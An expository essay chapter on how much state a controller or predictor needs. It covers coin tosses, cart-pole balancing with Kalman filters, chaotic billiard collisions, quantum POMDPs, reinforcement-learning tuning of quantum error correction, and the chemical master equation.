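A US quarter contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. It keeps its shape in the air, so twelve numbers describe its motion as a whole: three for the position of its centre, three for its orientation, and six for how fast these change. Most questions about a toss can be answered with fewer numbers.

A bettor wants to know which side to call. In 2007 Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery published a model which implies that the side facing up at the start is slightly more likely to win. Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026) explains it with two arrows. The first sticks straight out of the face that starts on top. The second represents the coin's angular momentum, which summarises its spin and keeps a fixed direction during the flight if air resistance is negligible. The first arrow circles the second at a constant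 angle ψ, and the height of its tip is

cos²ψ + sin²ψ cos θ

where θ measures how far round the circle it has gone. The starting face is on top whenever this number is positive. For a coin that turns exactly end over end, ψ is 90°, the first term vanishes, and each face is on top half the time. But a thumb usually also gives the coin some spin like a frisbee's, which tilts the second arrow. At ψ = 60° the height is 0.25 + 0.75 cos θ, which is positive for 60.8% of each cycle. Below 45° the coin wobbles without ever turning over.

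The model assumes that someone catches the coin and that, after a vigorous toss, the catch is equally likely to come at any point in the cycle, so the fractions of time are probabilities. Most human tosses are close to end over end. At an angle of 80°, the starting side has a probability of 0.510. Diaconis and colleagues estimated an average of about 0.51 from the tosses they measured.

Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, tested this with 48 people, 44 kinds of coin and 350,757 flips. The coin landed on its starting side 178,079 times, a rate of 0.508 with a 95% credible interval of 0.506 to 0.509. It came up heads at a rate of 0.500, so the bias favours the starting side rather than a particular face. Individual same-side rates ranged from 0.487 to 0.601, and the bias faded with practice, perhaps because people learned to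 toss with less wobble. The participants knew the hypothesis and might have manipulated the results, although Bartoš and colleagues think that unlikely. Excluding the four people with the highest rates lowers the overall same-side rate only to 0.506.

A bettor who cannot see the coin before the toss has no useful information to record and should treat heads and tails as equally likely. A bettor who can see it needs only one binary variable, the starting side. Bartoš and colleagues estimate that knowing this is worth about $19 over a thousand one-dollar bets. Knowing ψ as well would not change the call, because in the model the coin never has less than an even chance of landing on its starting side. But ψ would matter to a bettor who also decides how much to stake.

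An engineer who wants a machine that always tosses heads has a harder problem. Suppose the machine launches the coin upward at 2.45 metres per second, turning end over end 38 times a second. The coin returns to its launch height after 2 × 2.45/9.8 = 0.5 seconds, about the time Science News gives for a typical toss. It has then made 19 turns and shows the face it started with. It shows the same face if the number of turns is within a quarter turn of a whole number, so an error of up to 1.3% in the speed or the spin doesn't change the result. But if the coin lands 2 cm lower, it flies for another 8 milliseconds, makes an extra 0.3 of a turn, and shows the wrong face.

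The engineer therefore needs the launch speed, the spin and the height, as well as the starting side. Harvard engineers built a mechanical coin flipper for Diaconis, and TPR's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004) reports that a coin launched in exactly the same way landed the same way each time. Harder tosses leave less room for error. George's *How does a coin toss?* (2019) found by experiment a speed of roughly 4 metres per second. At 4 metres per second, the coin would make 31 turns and the permitted error would shrink to 0.8%.

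People are much less consistent. In *Can One Hear the Fate of a Coin*, an amateur's tosses of quarters spun at 55 turns per second, give or take 10, which amounts to five turns either way over half a second. Mahadevan and Yong, in *Probability, physics, and the coin toss*, plot launch speed against spin and find that the outcomes form alternating bands of heads and tails, which get narrower as the toss gets more vigorous. The engineer's machine stays within one band, while a person's tosses spread across many, so heads and tails come up about equally often. Joseph Keller proved in 1986 that for a coin turning end over end, the probability of heads approaches one half as speed and spin increase without limit. The bettor's even odds and the engineer's certainty follow from the same equations, applied to different amounts of knowledge about the launch.

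Someone might also ask how thick a coin must be to land on its edge a third of the time. If every orientation in space were equally likely, its thickness would have to be 0.354 of its diameter. But a coin that turns end over end passes through only some of those orientations, and Yong and Mahadevan (2010) show in *Probability, geometry, and dynamics in the toss of a thick coin* that a vigorous toss of this kind requires a ratio of 0.577. The chance of landing on edge depends on the coin's thickness, which the bettor and the engineer could ignore.

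None of the three requires tracking the atoms. The forces between atoms hold the coin in shape, and they cancel out in the equations for the motion of its centre and for its total angular momentum. Two quarters with the same shape, mass distribution and launch will turn in the same way, however their atoms jiggle.

### A pole on a cart

Nobody can change a coin's course once it is in the air. A pole hinged to the top of a cart needs constant correction. The agent pushes the cart left or right along a track to keep the pole upright. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, a standard test for reinforcement learning programs, describes the system by four numbers:

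- the cart's position on the track;
- the cart's velocity;
- the pole's angle from vertical;
- the pole's angular velocity, or how fast that angle is changing.

With a rigid pole and no friction, these four numbers and the push determine the next four. The examples below use the settings in OCaml's *package fehu*, which match Gymnasium's: a 1 kg cart, a 0.1 kg pole one metre long, pushes of 10 newtons, and a new decision every 0.02 seconds. An attempt ends if the pole leans more than 12° or the cart moves more than 2.4 metres from the centre.

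Now suppose the two velocity sensors are removed and the pole leans 2° to the right. If the reading 0.02 seconds earlier was 1.5°, the pole is moving right at 25° per second and, left alone, would pass the 12° limit after about 0.28 seconds. If the earlier reading was 2.5°, the pole is moving left at 25° per second and, left alone, would swing through the vertical and pass the limit on the other side after about 0.45 seconds. The latest angle is 2° in both cases, and only the earlier one distinguishes them. The cart's velocity can be calculated the same way. If the cart moved from 0.10 to 0.11 metres between readings, it is moving at 0.5 metres per second.

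This gives the average velocity over the last step, which differs slightly from the current velocity. One push changes the pole's angular velocity by about 17° per second within a step, so the average is off by about 8° per second. The agent can correct for this if it remembers which way it last pushed. Two successive pairs of positions and the last push can therefore replace the four original numbers. This illustrates Kalman's point about coordinates. The new state also consists partly of old readings, as Powell's three prices do.

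*Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (2025) describes a version of the task in which the agent sees only velocities and must add them up over time to infer the positions. The pole's angle affects these velocities, because gravity speeds up a leaning pole more the further it leans. But the cart and pole move in the same way anywhere on the track, so an agent that doesn't know where the cart started cannot work out from velocities alone how close the cart is to the end of the track. The agent could still keep the pole upright on an endless track, where the cart's position would not matter.

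### When the best estimate is enough

Subtracting two readings magnifies their errors. If each angle is typically wrong by 0.1°, the computed angular velocity is typically wrong by about 7° per second. Averaging over more readings would help, but the pole moves in the meantime. The Kalman filter combines old and new readings while allowing for this movement. Course notes by Makila list the Apollo programme and satellite navigation receivers among its uses.

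The filter is the belief update from the first section, specialised to linear systems with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. In a linear system, the next state is a weighted sum of the present state variables and the action, plus noise, and each reading is a weighted sum of the state variables, plus noise. If the belief starts as a bell curve, it remains one, so a mean and a measure of spread describe it completely. For the cart and pole, this takes four means, plus four variances and six covariances between pairs of variables for the spread.

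Each update has two parts. The filter first uses the equations of motion to predict the new state from the old estimate and the action, and widens the spread to allow for random disturbances. It then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new reading. For a single variable,

new mean = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

K = P / (P + R)

where P is the variance of the prediction and R the variance of the sensor's error. Suppose the filter predicts an angle of 2.0° with a typical error of 0.2°, and a sensor with a typical error of 0.4° reads 2.6°. Then P is 0.04, R is 0.16 and K is 0.2, so the new estimate is 2.12°. The new variance is (1 − K) × P = 0.032, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.18°.

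The variance does not depend on the reading of 2.6°, so a reading of 1.0° would have given a different mean but the same variance. Kalman's *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems* derives an equation for the variance that needs no data, so an engineer can compute the variance for every future step before switching the system on. Kalman and Bucy (1961) note that the equation's solution contains everything necessary to design the filter.

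If the cost is quadratic, meaning that it grows with the squares of the state and of the action, the agent can choose its actions from the mean alone. One step is enough to see why. Suppose the next state is s + a + w, where a is the action and w is noise with variance W, and that the agent pays the square of the next state plus a². If its belief about s has mean m and variance P, the expected cost is

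(m + a)² + a² + P + W

The spread P increases the cost but doesn't change which action minimizes it, which is a = −m/2 for any P. Over many steps, the agent would also have to consider whether its actions now could narrow its belief later, but here they can't, because the spread doesn't depend on them. The best action is therefore the one that would be best if s were known to equal m.

Control theorists call this setting linear-quadratic-Gaussian control. Here, an agent that treats its best guess as certain, like the one Bozkurt and colleagues studied, does as well as one that accounts for its uncertainty. The mean and the time form an information state, since the time determines the spread. The tiger problem was different because listening narrowed the belief and opening a door on a best guess alone could bring a penalty of 100.

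The cart and pole only approximately meet these conditions. Gravity's effect on the pole depends on the sine of the pole's angle, which is nearly proportional to the angle up to 12° but not at 60°. The end of the track also breaks the quadratic rule. Suppose the cart's estimated position is 2.3 metres and going beyond 2.4 metres ends the attempt. If the estimate's typical error is 1 cm, the cart is almost certainly safe. If it is 10 cm, there is a 16% chance the cart has already gone too far. The mean is the same in both cases, so the agent also needs to know the typical error to judge whether the attempt is still under way.

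A simpler agent may also do well enough. According to *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025), agents that use only their current observation perform well on noisy versions of the cart-pole task. The filter makes better use of the data, but it may improve performance on such a task only slightly.

### What an extra digit of precision buys

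The coin's atoms don't matter to the bettor or the engineer because the coin is rigid. In other mechanical systems the atoms eventually do matter, but knowing almost all of the microstate helps little.

Imagine billiard balls standing in a straight line on a very long, frictionless table, with their centres eleven diameters apart. A player aims the first ball at the centre of the second but is off by a small angle δ. When the balls touch, the first has travelled ten diameters and is about 10δ diameters to one side of the line. The second ball leaves along the line joining the two centres, which are now one diameter apart, so its direction is off by about 10δ. When it hits the third ball, that ball's direction is off by about 100δ, and each later collision multiplies the error by about ten. Once the error exceeds about 0.09 radians, or 5°, a ball misses the next one.

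| Error in the first direction (radians) | Sideways error at the first contact, for balls 5.7 cm wide | Collisions before a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.6 mm | 2 |
| 10⁻⁶ | About a hundredth of the width of a hair | 5 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | Less than the width of an atom | 9 |
| 10⁻²¹ | Less than a millionth of the width of a proton | 20 |

Each extra decimal digit of precision extends the prediction by one collision, so measuring a billion times more precisely would add only nine. The error grows exponentially, which is what physicists mean by sensitivity to initial conditions. By about the tenth collision, the result depends on individual atoms at the balls' surfaces, so a description that leaves them out can't predict it. In Newton's mechanics, the microstate determines the result, but if an agent is at all uncertain about the microstate, its belief spreads out tenfold with each collision until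 it predicts no better than a rough record of how often such chains break.

The errors in a coin toss grow more slowly if someone catches the coin. A 1% error in spin remains a 1% error, so the error in the number of turns grows only in proportion to time. With ten times the precision, the engineer can predict ten times as many turns. But according to Li (2023), in *Dynamics and Probability in the Toss of a Coin*, bouncing and air resistance make the toss acutely sensitive to initial conditions, so an engineer whose machine drops the coin on a table cannot rely on launch measurements that were good enough for a catch.

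The unattended pole resembles the billiard balls. If it starts at rest 0.001° from vertical, it passes the 12° limit after about 2.5 seconds. Starting it ten times closer to vertical adds only 0.6 seconds. But an agent that reads the angle every 0.02 seconds doesn't have to predict that far ahead. Between readings, an error in its estimate grows by only about 8%, and the next reading corrects it. With rough measurements and frequent pushes, the agent can keep the pole up far longer than it would stay up unattended, even from the most precise feasible start.

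### When dropped variables return

Whether the short descriptions in this section suffice depends on how long the motion lasts and how accurate the answer must be. The engineer's formula ignores air drag. By a rough estimate for a quarter, drag shortens the toss at 2.45 metres per second by about a tenth of a turn, which the machine can tolerate, and a toss at 4 metres per second by about half a turn, which is enough to reverse the result. Steady drag requires correcting the formula, not adding a state variable, because the same launch still gives the same landing. Draughts would require a new variable, because the coin's motion would then depend on how the air was moving. Mahadevan and Yong note that fluid resistance makes the problem enormously more complex for a coin sinking through a jar of water.

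A flexible pole also needs extra variables, because its tip may lean one way while its base leans the other. Describing even the simplest vibration takes two more numbers, the amount of bend and how fast it is changing. The designer can usually ignore a stiff pole's vibrations, which are small and die out quickly. But a pole like a fishing rod may sway slowly enough for the agent's pushes to make the swaying worse. The designer could tell that variables were missing if the same four numbers, followed by the same push, led to different motions. An agent without a bend sensor might then recover the missing variables from a longer run of past angles, just as it recovered the velocity from two.

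A longer task can have the same effect on a rigid pole. The charge in the cart's battery is irrelevant to a ten-second demonstration, but over an afternoon the battery runs down and the same command produces a weaker push. An agent that ignores the charge will then correct the pole too gently.

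## Quantum mechanics: control through measurements that disturb the system

Reading the pole's angle doesn't move the pole, so better sensors would bring the agent closer to the full Newtonian state, whether or not it needed the extra detail. But measuring an atom or a very small electrical circuit usually changes it, and no particle has an exact position and an exact velocity at the same time. Physicists specify the microstate of such a system completely with a quantum state instead of a list of positions and velocities. No sensor can read a quantum state directly, and nobody could write one down in full for more than a few dozen interacting particles. Experimenters still control quantum systems, using much shorter descriptions.

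### A qubit and its density matrix

The simplest quantum system is a qubit, which gives one of two results, 0 or 1, whenever someone measures it. Two numbers called amplitudes describe it, and their squares are the probabilities of the two results. If the amplitudes are 0.6 and 0.8, a measurement gives 0 with probability 0.36 and 1 with probability 0.64. If the result is 0, the amplitudes become 1 and 0, so a second measurement gives 0 again and the original amplitudes are lost. Amplitudes can be complex numbers, but the examples here need only real ones, positive or negative.

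A qubit with two non-zero amplitudes is in a superposition. When both are 1/√2, or about 0.71, each result has a probability of 0.5, as for a coin hidden under a cup. The difference from a coin appears when the agent rotates the qubit before measuring it. One standard rotation turns amplitudes a and b into

(a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2

The equal superposition then has amplitudes 1 and 0, so the result is certain to be 0. If the qubit had been either 0 or 1 all along, like the coin, the rotation would have made both results equally likely. With starting amplitudes of 0.71 and −0.71, the result is certain to be 1.

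The density matrix ρ represents both superpositions and ordinary uncertainty. For one qubit, it is a 2 × 2 table with the probabilities of 0 and 1 on the diagonal. The off-diagonal term, c, appears twice and is the product of the two amplitudes. An agent unsure which state the qubit is in averages the possible tables, weighted by their probabilities. After the rotation above, the probability of measuring 0 is 0.5 + c.

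Suppose one experimenter tosses a coin to choose between preparing a 0 and a 1, so c is 0. Another tosses a coin to choose between the superpositions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), so c is the average of 0.5 and −0.5, which is also 0. Both diagonal entries are 0.5 in each case. The two density matrices are therefore identical, and no measurement of the qubit can reveal which experimenter prepared it. The density matrix is the same for all histories that lead to the same predictions for every future measurement.

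### A measurement that is right 90% of the time

A measurement that reveals less can also disturb less. *Improving robustness of quantum feedback control with reinforcement learning* (Guatto, Susto and Ticozzi, 2024) models imprecise measurements of a three-level system, and the same method works for a qubit. Suppose a sensor reports the qubit's value correctly with probability 0.9. A reading of 0 multiplies the amplitude for 0 by √0.9 and the amplitude for 1 by √0.1, and both are then rescaled so that their squares add up to 1. An equal superposition becomes one with amplitudes of about 0.95 and 0.32. The probabilities of 0 and 1 are then 0.9 and 0.1, and c is √0.9 × √0.1 = 0.3.

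The first two numbers are exactly what the belief update would give for a coin under a cup and a report that is right 90% of the time. The 0.3 has no counterpart for a coin. Whether it matters depends on what the agent does next:

| State of the qubit | Off-diagonal term | Chance of 0 if measured now | Chance of 0 if rotated first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal superposition | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Equal superposition after the sensor reads 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
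| A 0 or a 1, with odds of nine to one | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

If the agent measures the same quantity again, the sensor will read 0 a second time with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 in both of the last two rows. An agent whose actions and rewards concern only the qubit's value can therefore drop the off-diagonal term, and the two probabilities are an information state for it. An agent that can rotate the qubit needs the term. Without it, the agent would predict a 0 after the rotation with probability 0.5, when the actual probability is 0.8.

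The reading also weakened the superposition, whereas listening left the tiger where it was. Before the reading, the rotation would have produced a 0 for certain, and now it does so with probability 0.8. This drop is the same if nobody looks at the sensor, because c is 0.3 after either reading. If a second reading agrees with the first, c falls to about 0.11. If it disagrees, which happens 18% of the time, the two readings cancel as opposite growls do. Each amplitude has then been multiplied once by √0.9 and once by √0.1, so the original superposition returns exactly.

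### From belief states to quantum states

Barry, Barry and Aaronson (2014), in *Quantum POMDPs*, turned this bookkeeping into a general decision process. Their quantum observable Markov decision process (QOMDP) has six parts:

- S, the system's possible quantum states, written as density matrices;
- Ω, a set of possible observations;
- A, a set of actions, each of which comes with one matrix K for every observation;
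- R, a matrix for each action, from which the agent can compute the expected reward in any state;
- γ, the discount factor;
- ρ₀, the starting state.

If the agent takes action a in state ρ, the probability of observation o and the new state are

Pr(o | ρ, a) = Tr(K ρ K†)

ρ′ = K ρ K† / Pr(o | ρ, a)

where K is the matrix for that action and observation. Tr stands for the sum of the diagonal entries, and K† is K with its rows and columns exchanged and any complex numbers conjugated. When the 90% sensor reads 0, K has √0.9 and √0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A single matrix does the work of a POMDP's separate tables for transitions and observations, T and O, because an observation is also a change to the system.

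The density matrix behaves much like a belief state. The agent starts from ρ₀ and updates ρ after every action and observation, so it can always calculate ρ without measuring it. If the off-diagonal terms of ρ are always zero, the diagonal is an ordinary belief state and the QOMDP is an ordinary POMDP.

In the tiger problem, the tiger is behind one particular door, and the agent's belief describes its ignorance of which one. Barry and colleagues write that a quantum system, by contrast, can be in a superposition "for which no underlying 'real' state exists". On their account, an agent that knows a qubit is in an equal superposition knows everything about it and still cannot predict the result of the next measurement. The quantum state is then both the microstate and the agent's summary of its history.

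Interpretations of quantum mechanics differ on whether there is an underlying physical state beyond the quantum state. In de Broglie-Bohm theory, particles have definite positions at all times, and the quantum state determines how they move. In the many-worlds interpretation, the quantum state is itself the physical reality, and every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch. QBists hold that the quantum state expresses an agent's degrees of belief about its own future experiences, which would make it a belief state with no underlying state S. All three give the same predictions for the experiments in this section, so an agent can use the update rule without choosing between them.

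Quantum states do make it harder to determine whether some plan is certain to reach a goal within a finite number of steps. For a POMDP, an algorithm can always answer this question. Since only certainty counts, it can ignore the sizes of the probabilities and record which states are still possible, and a finite set of states has only finitely many such combinations. This method fails for amplitudes because they can cancel. The superpositions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) both have two non-zero amplitudes, yet the rotation turns one into a certain 0 and the other into a certain 1. Barry and colleagues prove that the question is undecidable for QOMDPs, so no algorithm can answer it in every case. For the usual question of whether a plan can earn a given reward, quantum and ordinary problems are equally hard.

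An agent that doesn't know the matrices K cannot update ρ, and it cannot fully recover the matrices from experience. Lumbreras, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement learning for quantum processes with memory* that infinitely many hidden quantum systems produce the same statistics. Their agent therefore models only the probabilities of what it can observe, an approach similar to the predictive representations that Littman and colleagues proposed for ordinary systems. They prove that the agent's total shortfall in reward grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode tends to zero. The proof assumes that the observations carry enough information to tell different states of the hidden memory apart.

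### What the full state would cost

A system of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for every string of n zeros and ones. Each extra qubit doubles the number of amplitudes, whereas each extra particle in Newtonian mechanics adds only six numbers to the description. Fifty qubits have about 10¹⁵ amplitudes, which would take about 18 petabytes to store at 16 bytes each. Qubits that have never interacted can be described separately, with two amplitudes each, but interactions generally entangle them, and separate descriptions are then incomplete.

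A belief about n ordinary bits also needs 2ⁿ entries, but those entries describe someone's uncertainty, and anyone who can see the bits can replace them with a list of n values. No such list exists for a general quantum state.

Measurement makes the problem worse. Each sharp measurement of a qubit yields one bit and destroys the amplitudes, so an experimenter can estimate them only by preparing the same state many times and measuring it in different ways. Estimating a single probability to within about 0.01 takes about 2,500 runs, and the density matrix of ten qubits contains about a million independent numbers. *Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Technology*, a review by Bukov and Marquardt (2026), lists the exponential growth in the resources needed for this reconstruction, called tomography, among the restrictions that distinguish quantum control. The review also treats the decision to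 measure as an action, because measuring changes the system.

Exponential growth and measurement disturbance are separate reasons for a controller to do without the full state. Exponential growth would be an obstacle even if measurements were harmless, and measurements disturb even a single qubit. Bukov and Marquardt first define the state of an agent's environment as a complete description of the physical system, but controlling one circuit does not require "the wavefunction of the entire universe." They add that researchers are often interested only in some property of the system, and that a few effective variables sufficient for that property can serve as the state instead.

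### Protecting amplitudes without learning them

In quantum error correction, a controller must preserve amplitudes without learning them. Suppose a computation has left a qubit with amplitudes α and β, and noise occasionally flips a qubit, exchanging 0 and 1. The three-qubit bit-flip code encodes this qubit in three, with amplitude α on the string 000 and β on 111. The three qubits have eight amplitudes, and the other six start at zero. Flipping one qubit moves α and β to a different pair of strings.

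The controller finds the flip with two parity checks. One tests whether the first and second qubits agree, and the other whether the second and third do. Extra qubits, called ancillas, carry the results, so the controller never measures the three data qubits individually.

| Flipped qubit | String with amplitude α | String with amplitude β | First and second agree? | Second and third agree? | Correction |
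|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 000 | 111 | Yes | Yes | None |
| First | 100 | 011 | No | Yes | Flip the first |
| Second | 010 | 101 | No | No | Flip the second |
| Third | 001 | 110 | Yes | No | Flip the third |

In every row, both strings give the same two check results. The controller therefore learns nothing about α and β from the checks, which leave both amplitudes unchanged. If α = 0.6, β = 0.8 and no qubit had flipped, measuring the data qubits directly would give 000 with probability 0.36 or 111 with probability 0.64. Either way, the measurement would destroy the superposition, and the original amplitudes could no longer be recovered from the qubits.

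The two answers, known as the syndrome, are all the controller needs to choose a correction if at most one qubit has flipped. If each qubit flips independently with probability 0.01, two or more flip about 0.03% of the time. If the first and second qubits flip, for example, the syndrome is the same as if only the third had flipped. The controller then flips the third, which exchanges α and β and causes a logical error, an error in the protected information itself.

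The disturbance that measurement causes is useful here. Noise may flip the first qubit only slightly, leaving an amplitude of √0.99 for no flip and √0.01 for a flip. The parity checks force the qubits into one case or the other, so the controller does not need to find out how large the error was. With probability 0.99 the result is no flip, and the small error disappears. Otherwise the result is a complete flip, which the controller can reverse.

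This description fails for other kinds of noise. An error that changes the sign of β leaves both parities unchanged, so the controller needs a different code to detect it. If the checks are unreliable, the controller has to keep earlier syndromes as well as the latest one, because a false alarm and a real flip look the same at first, but a real flip will usually show up again in the next check.

### Agents that see one bit, or only a clock

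*Model-Free Quantum Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Sivak, Eickbusch and colleagues, 2021) was an early demonstration that an agent could learn quantum control without receiving the quantum state. Many earlier agents had received the state from a simulator, but a laboratory cannot provide it. Sivak and colleagues simulated an oscillator coupled to a qubit, keeping only the lowest 100 of the oscillator's infinitely many energy levels, so the simulated system had 200 amplitudes. The agent could observe the system only by measuring the qubit, which gave at most one bit each time.

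One task was to put the oscillator into a state with exactly n photons, for each n from 1 to 10. Each attempt had five steps, and the agent chose 17 control settings at each step. A final measurement tested for n photons, and the agent received +1 if the test succeeded and −1 if it failed. On any single attempt, a worse set of settings can easily beat a better one by luck, so the agent tried slightly different settings each time and made small adjustments after each batch of a thousand attempts.

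After four million attempts, it reached a fidelity, the probability that an ideal test would find the target state, above 0.99 for all ten target states. With the same number of attempts, Nelder–Mead, a standard search method, exceeded 0.99 only for one and two photons, and simulated annealing only for one.

In this task the agent made no measurements between steps, and its only input was the current step number. That was enough because every attempt began in the same state and involved no randomness, so the step number and the agent's fixed schedule determined the quantum state. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Quantum Control using Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration*, write that in such tasks the "state" in the learning algorithm is "only a placeholder for time". The agent in *Quantum control of solid state qubits via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also observes only the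 elapsed time. A system with 200 amplitudes can therefore have an information state with five values, although designing the schedule may take millions of attempts.

A clock is not enough when random measurement results affect what the agent should do next. In another task, Sivak and colleagues made one of the controls imperfect, and the agent learned to compensate using the one-bit measurements. Such an agent has to remember its results, and it may do this badly. Guatto and colleagues compared agents that received a running estimate of the density matrix with one that received only its latest measurement result and action and had to build up its own memory in a recurrent network. Each had to bring a simulated three-level system to a target level with a fidelity of at least 0.9. The agent without the estimate could do this despite considerable noise when measurements identified the level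 correctly 80% of the time, but not when the accuracy was 70% or lower.

A formula computed the estimate from the known starting state, the actions and the measurement results, so the estimate contained no extra observations. It did add a model of the system, which the other agent didn't have. The comparison doesn't test memory alone, because the agents also learned from different rewards.

### Tuning a processor while it corrects errors

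Sivak later led a much larger experiment at Google, reported in *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (Sivak, Morvan and colleagues, 2025). It used the Willow processor and mainly the surface code, which spreads one protected qubit over a square grid and checks for sign errors as well as flips. The pulses that operate the qubits must be tuned precisely, and the best settings drift as the hardware's condition changes. The usual remedy is to stop the computation and recalibrate, which would be a serious problem for computations that run for days or months.

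The agent in this experiment adjusts over a thousand settings, such as the frequency and strength of pulses. It learns from detection events, which occur when parity checks give a result that an error-free circuit would not. The agent tries to reduce the average rate of these events rather than the rate of logical errors, because logical errors are rare in a good code and measuring their rate takes many cycles. During a real computation, nobody would also know the correct logical state to compare with. Each check involves only nearby qubits, so the agent can attribute a change in one check's detection rate to the few hundred settings that could have caused it.

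For each setting, the agent keeps a best guess and a spread, which together define a distribution. It draws trial settings from these distributions, runs the error-correction cycles, and shifts the distributions towards the trials that produced fewer detection events. The largest version has more than two thousand settings, so the agent keeps a few thousand numbers. It does not represent any of the roughly 10²⁹ amplitudes that describe the 97 data and measurement qubits of that code.

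The same detection events also go to a decoder, the program that works out which logical corrections to make. The decoder needs a record of which checks fired and when, because that pattern points to particular errors, while the tuning agent needs only how often each check fires. Both programs use the same data to control the same processor, but they keep different summaries because their purposes differ.

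After experts had calibrated the processor as well as they could, the agent reduced the logical error rate by about another 20%. The largest code then made roughly one logical error in 1,300 cycles. When the researchers deliberately made some settings drift, the agent kept the logical error rate 2.4 times as stable as fixed settings did, and 3.5 times as stable when the decoder was adjusted as well. In simulations with up to about 40,000 settings, the agent learned equally fast for all code sizes.

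These experiments repeated a short procedure many times, preparing the protected state afresh for each run. The researchers have only simulated tuning during one long computation, where the agent's trial settings would cause some errors. In those simulations, tuning did more good than harm only if the drift was slow, with a cycle longer than about 150 rounds of learning. High-energy particles that strike the chip cause disturbances too brief for the agent to follow.

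### When to check for errors

*Reinforcement Learning Control of Information Erasure in Quantum Error Correction* (Bagunu, 2026) has an agent decide when to make the checks, without changing the pulses. The system is the three-qubit code with two ancillas, but it stores only an ordinary bit, as 000 or 111. The qubits never enter a superposition, so an ordinary belief over the 2⁵ = 32 possible strings describes them, and the problem is a POMDP. The main source of error is decay, which turns a 1 into a 0.

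In each round the agent may skip the checks or make them. If it makes them, it decides whether to keep the record on the ancillas or erase it, and whether to correct an error at once or leave the correction to software at the end. Erasing a record releases heat, so Bagunu has the agent minimize the probability of a logical error plus a weight multiplied by the heat.

When heat carries no penalty, the best plan is to check only once, in the last round, just before the final readout. For four rounds, in a model fitted to an IBM processor, this gives a logical error rate of 0.27%. Never checking and taking a majority vote at the end gives 0.48%, and the standard practice of checking, correcting and erasing in every round gives 0.84%. Checks take time and introduce errors, and a qubit that the agent restores to 1 early can decay again. For four to ten rounds, the single late check lowers the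 error rate by 36–44% compared with the best of the other fixed schedules that Bagunu tried.

This plan needs only the round number. An agent that saw only that number found the plan with four, six and eight rounds, as did agents that received the full 32-entry belief. With ten rounds, the agent that saw only the round number settled on two late checks, which was 11% worse.

Penalizing heat changes what the agent has to remember, even though the qubits and their noise stay the same. With a moderate penalty and four rounds, the best plan is to check in round three, and to check again in round four only if the first check signalled an error. If nothing has changed since the first check, the second returns the ancillas to zero, which clears the record without the heat of erasing it. The agent must therefore remember the result from round three as well as the round number. If the penalty is high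 enough, it is best never to check, and the agent doesn't need to remember any syndromes.

Learning was harder at the moderate heat penalty. Adding any single check to a plan with none raises the total cost, so an agent that improved its plan in small steps never checked, and its total cost was 12% above the optimum. Bagunu got within 0.2% of the optimum by first training the agent with no heat penalty and then raising the penalty.

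On two real IBM processors, the 32 strings did not capture everything that affected the results. In the first test, Bagunu predicted an error rate of 0.70% for the majority vote but measured 2.36%, partly because a qubit gave a wrong reading 2.1% of the time, not the 0.1% given in the published calibration. Bagunu then measured the qubits' properties during each experiment. With these measurements, the model predicted the results well for plans without checks. It still underestimated the errors of plans with checks, partly because one ancilla raised a false alarm in about 3.5% of checks.

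Later experiments confirmed that frequent checking increases errors. The single late check beat the majority vote in one comparison on healthy qubits, but not in two others, where one data qubit was decaying several times faster than usual. Bagunu cannot say whether the faster decay caused the different results. A controller with a fixed calibration treats each qubit's decay rate as constant, but on these processors the rate changed so much between experiments that it had to be remeasured each time.

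## Chemistry: which quantities to track in a stirred reactor

We can predict how likely a particular qubit is to decay in the next microsecond, but not exactly when it will decay. The same is true of a molecule that can turn into another substance by itself. But a flask holds so many molecules that the randomness nearly always averages out, so a chemist can predict how much of the original substance will be left in an hour without tracking individual molecules.

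Take a litre of water in which two isomers, A and B, slowly turn into the same product, C. Isomers are molecules made of the same atoms in different arrangements. If A and B together amount to a thousandth of a mole, the flask holds about 6 × 10²⁰ of them among 3 × 10²⁵ molecules of water. A chemist could describe this mixture at four levels:

| Level | Size of the description | When a chemist needs it |
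|---|---|---|
| Position and velocity of every molecule | At least 2 × 10²⁶ numbers | To find out which reactions occur |
| Count of each kind of molecule | Three whole numbers | When there are only a few molecules of some kind |
| Concentration of each substance | Three continuous quantities | For most flasks and industrial reactors |
| Quantities that a plant operator controls | One or two, such as a temperature | To run the reactor from day to day |

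### From positions to counts

In a well-stirred mixture, a molecule usually collides with its neighbours very many times before it reacts. These collisions soon randomize its position and velocity, so knowing their current values hardly helps predict when it will react. *Modelling Biological and Ecological Systems with the Calculus of Wrapped Compartments* (2022) lists the conditions for ignoring positions and velocities and tracking only molecule counts: good stirring, a constant volume, and thermal equilibrium at a constant temperature.

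The counts then have the Markov property. Each reaction j has a propensity aⱼ(n), its probability per unit of time when the counts are n, and it changes the counts by νⱼ. The chemical master equation describes how the probability of each set of counts changes:

dP(n, t)/dt = Σⱼ [ aⱼ(n − νⱼ) P(n − νⱼ, t) − aⱼ(n) P(n, t) ]

The first term is the probability flowing into n from other counts, and the second is the probability flowing out. In POMDP terms, n is the model state, the propensities take the place of T, and P is the belief of an observer who knows how the mixture started and never looks at it again. In *Derivation of the chemical master equation*, the physicist Daniel Gillespie (1992) derived the equation for a gas that is well stirred and in thermal equilibrium, although many chemists had thought that only experiments could justify it.

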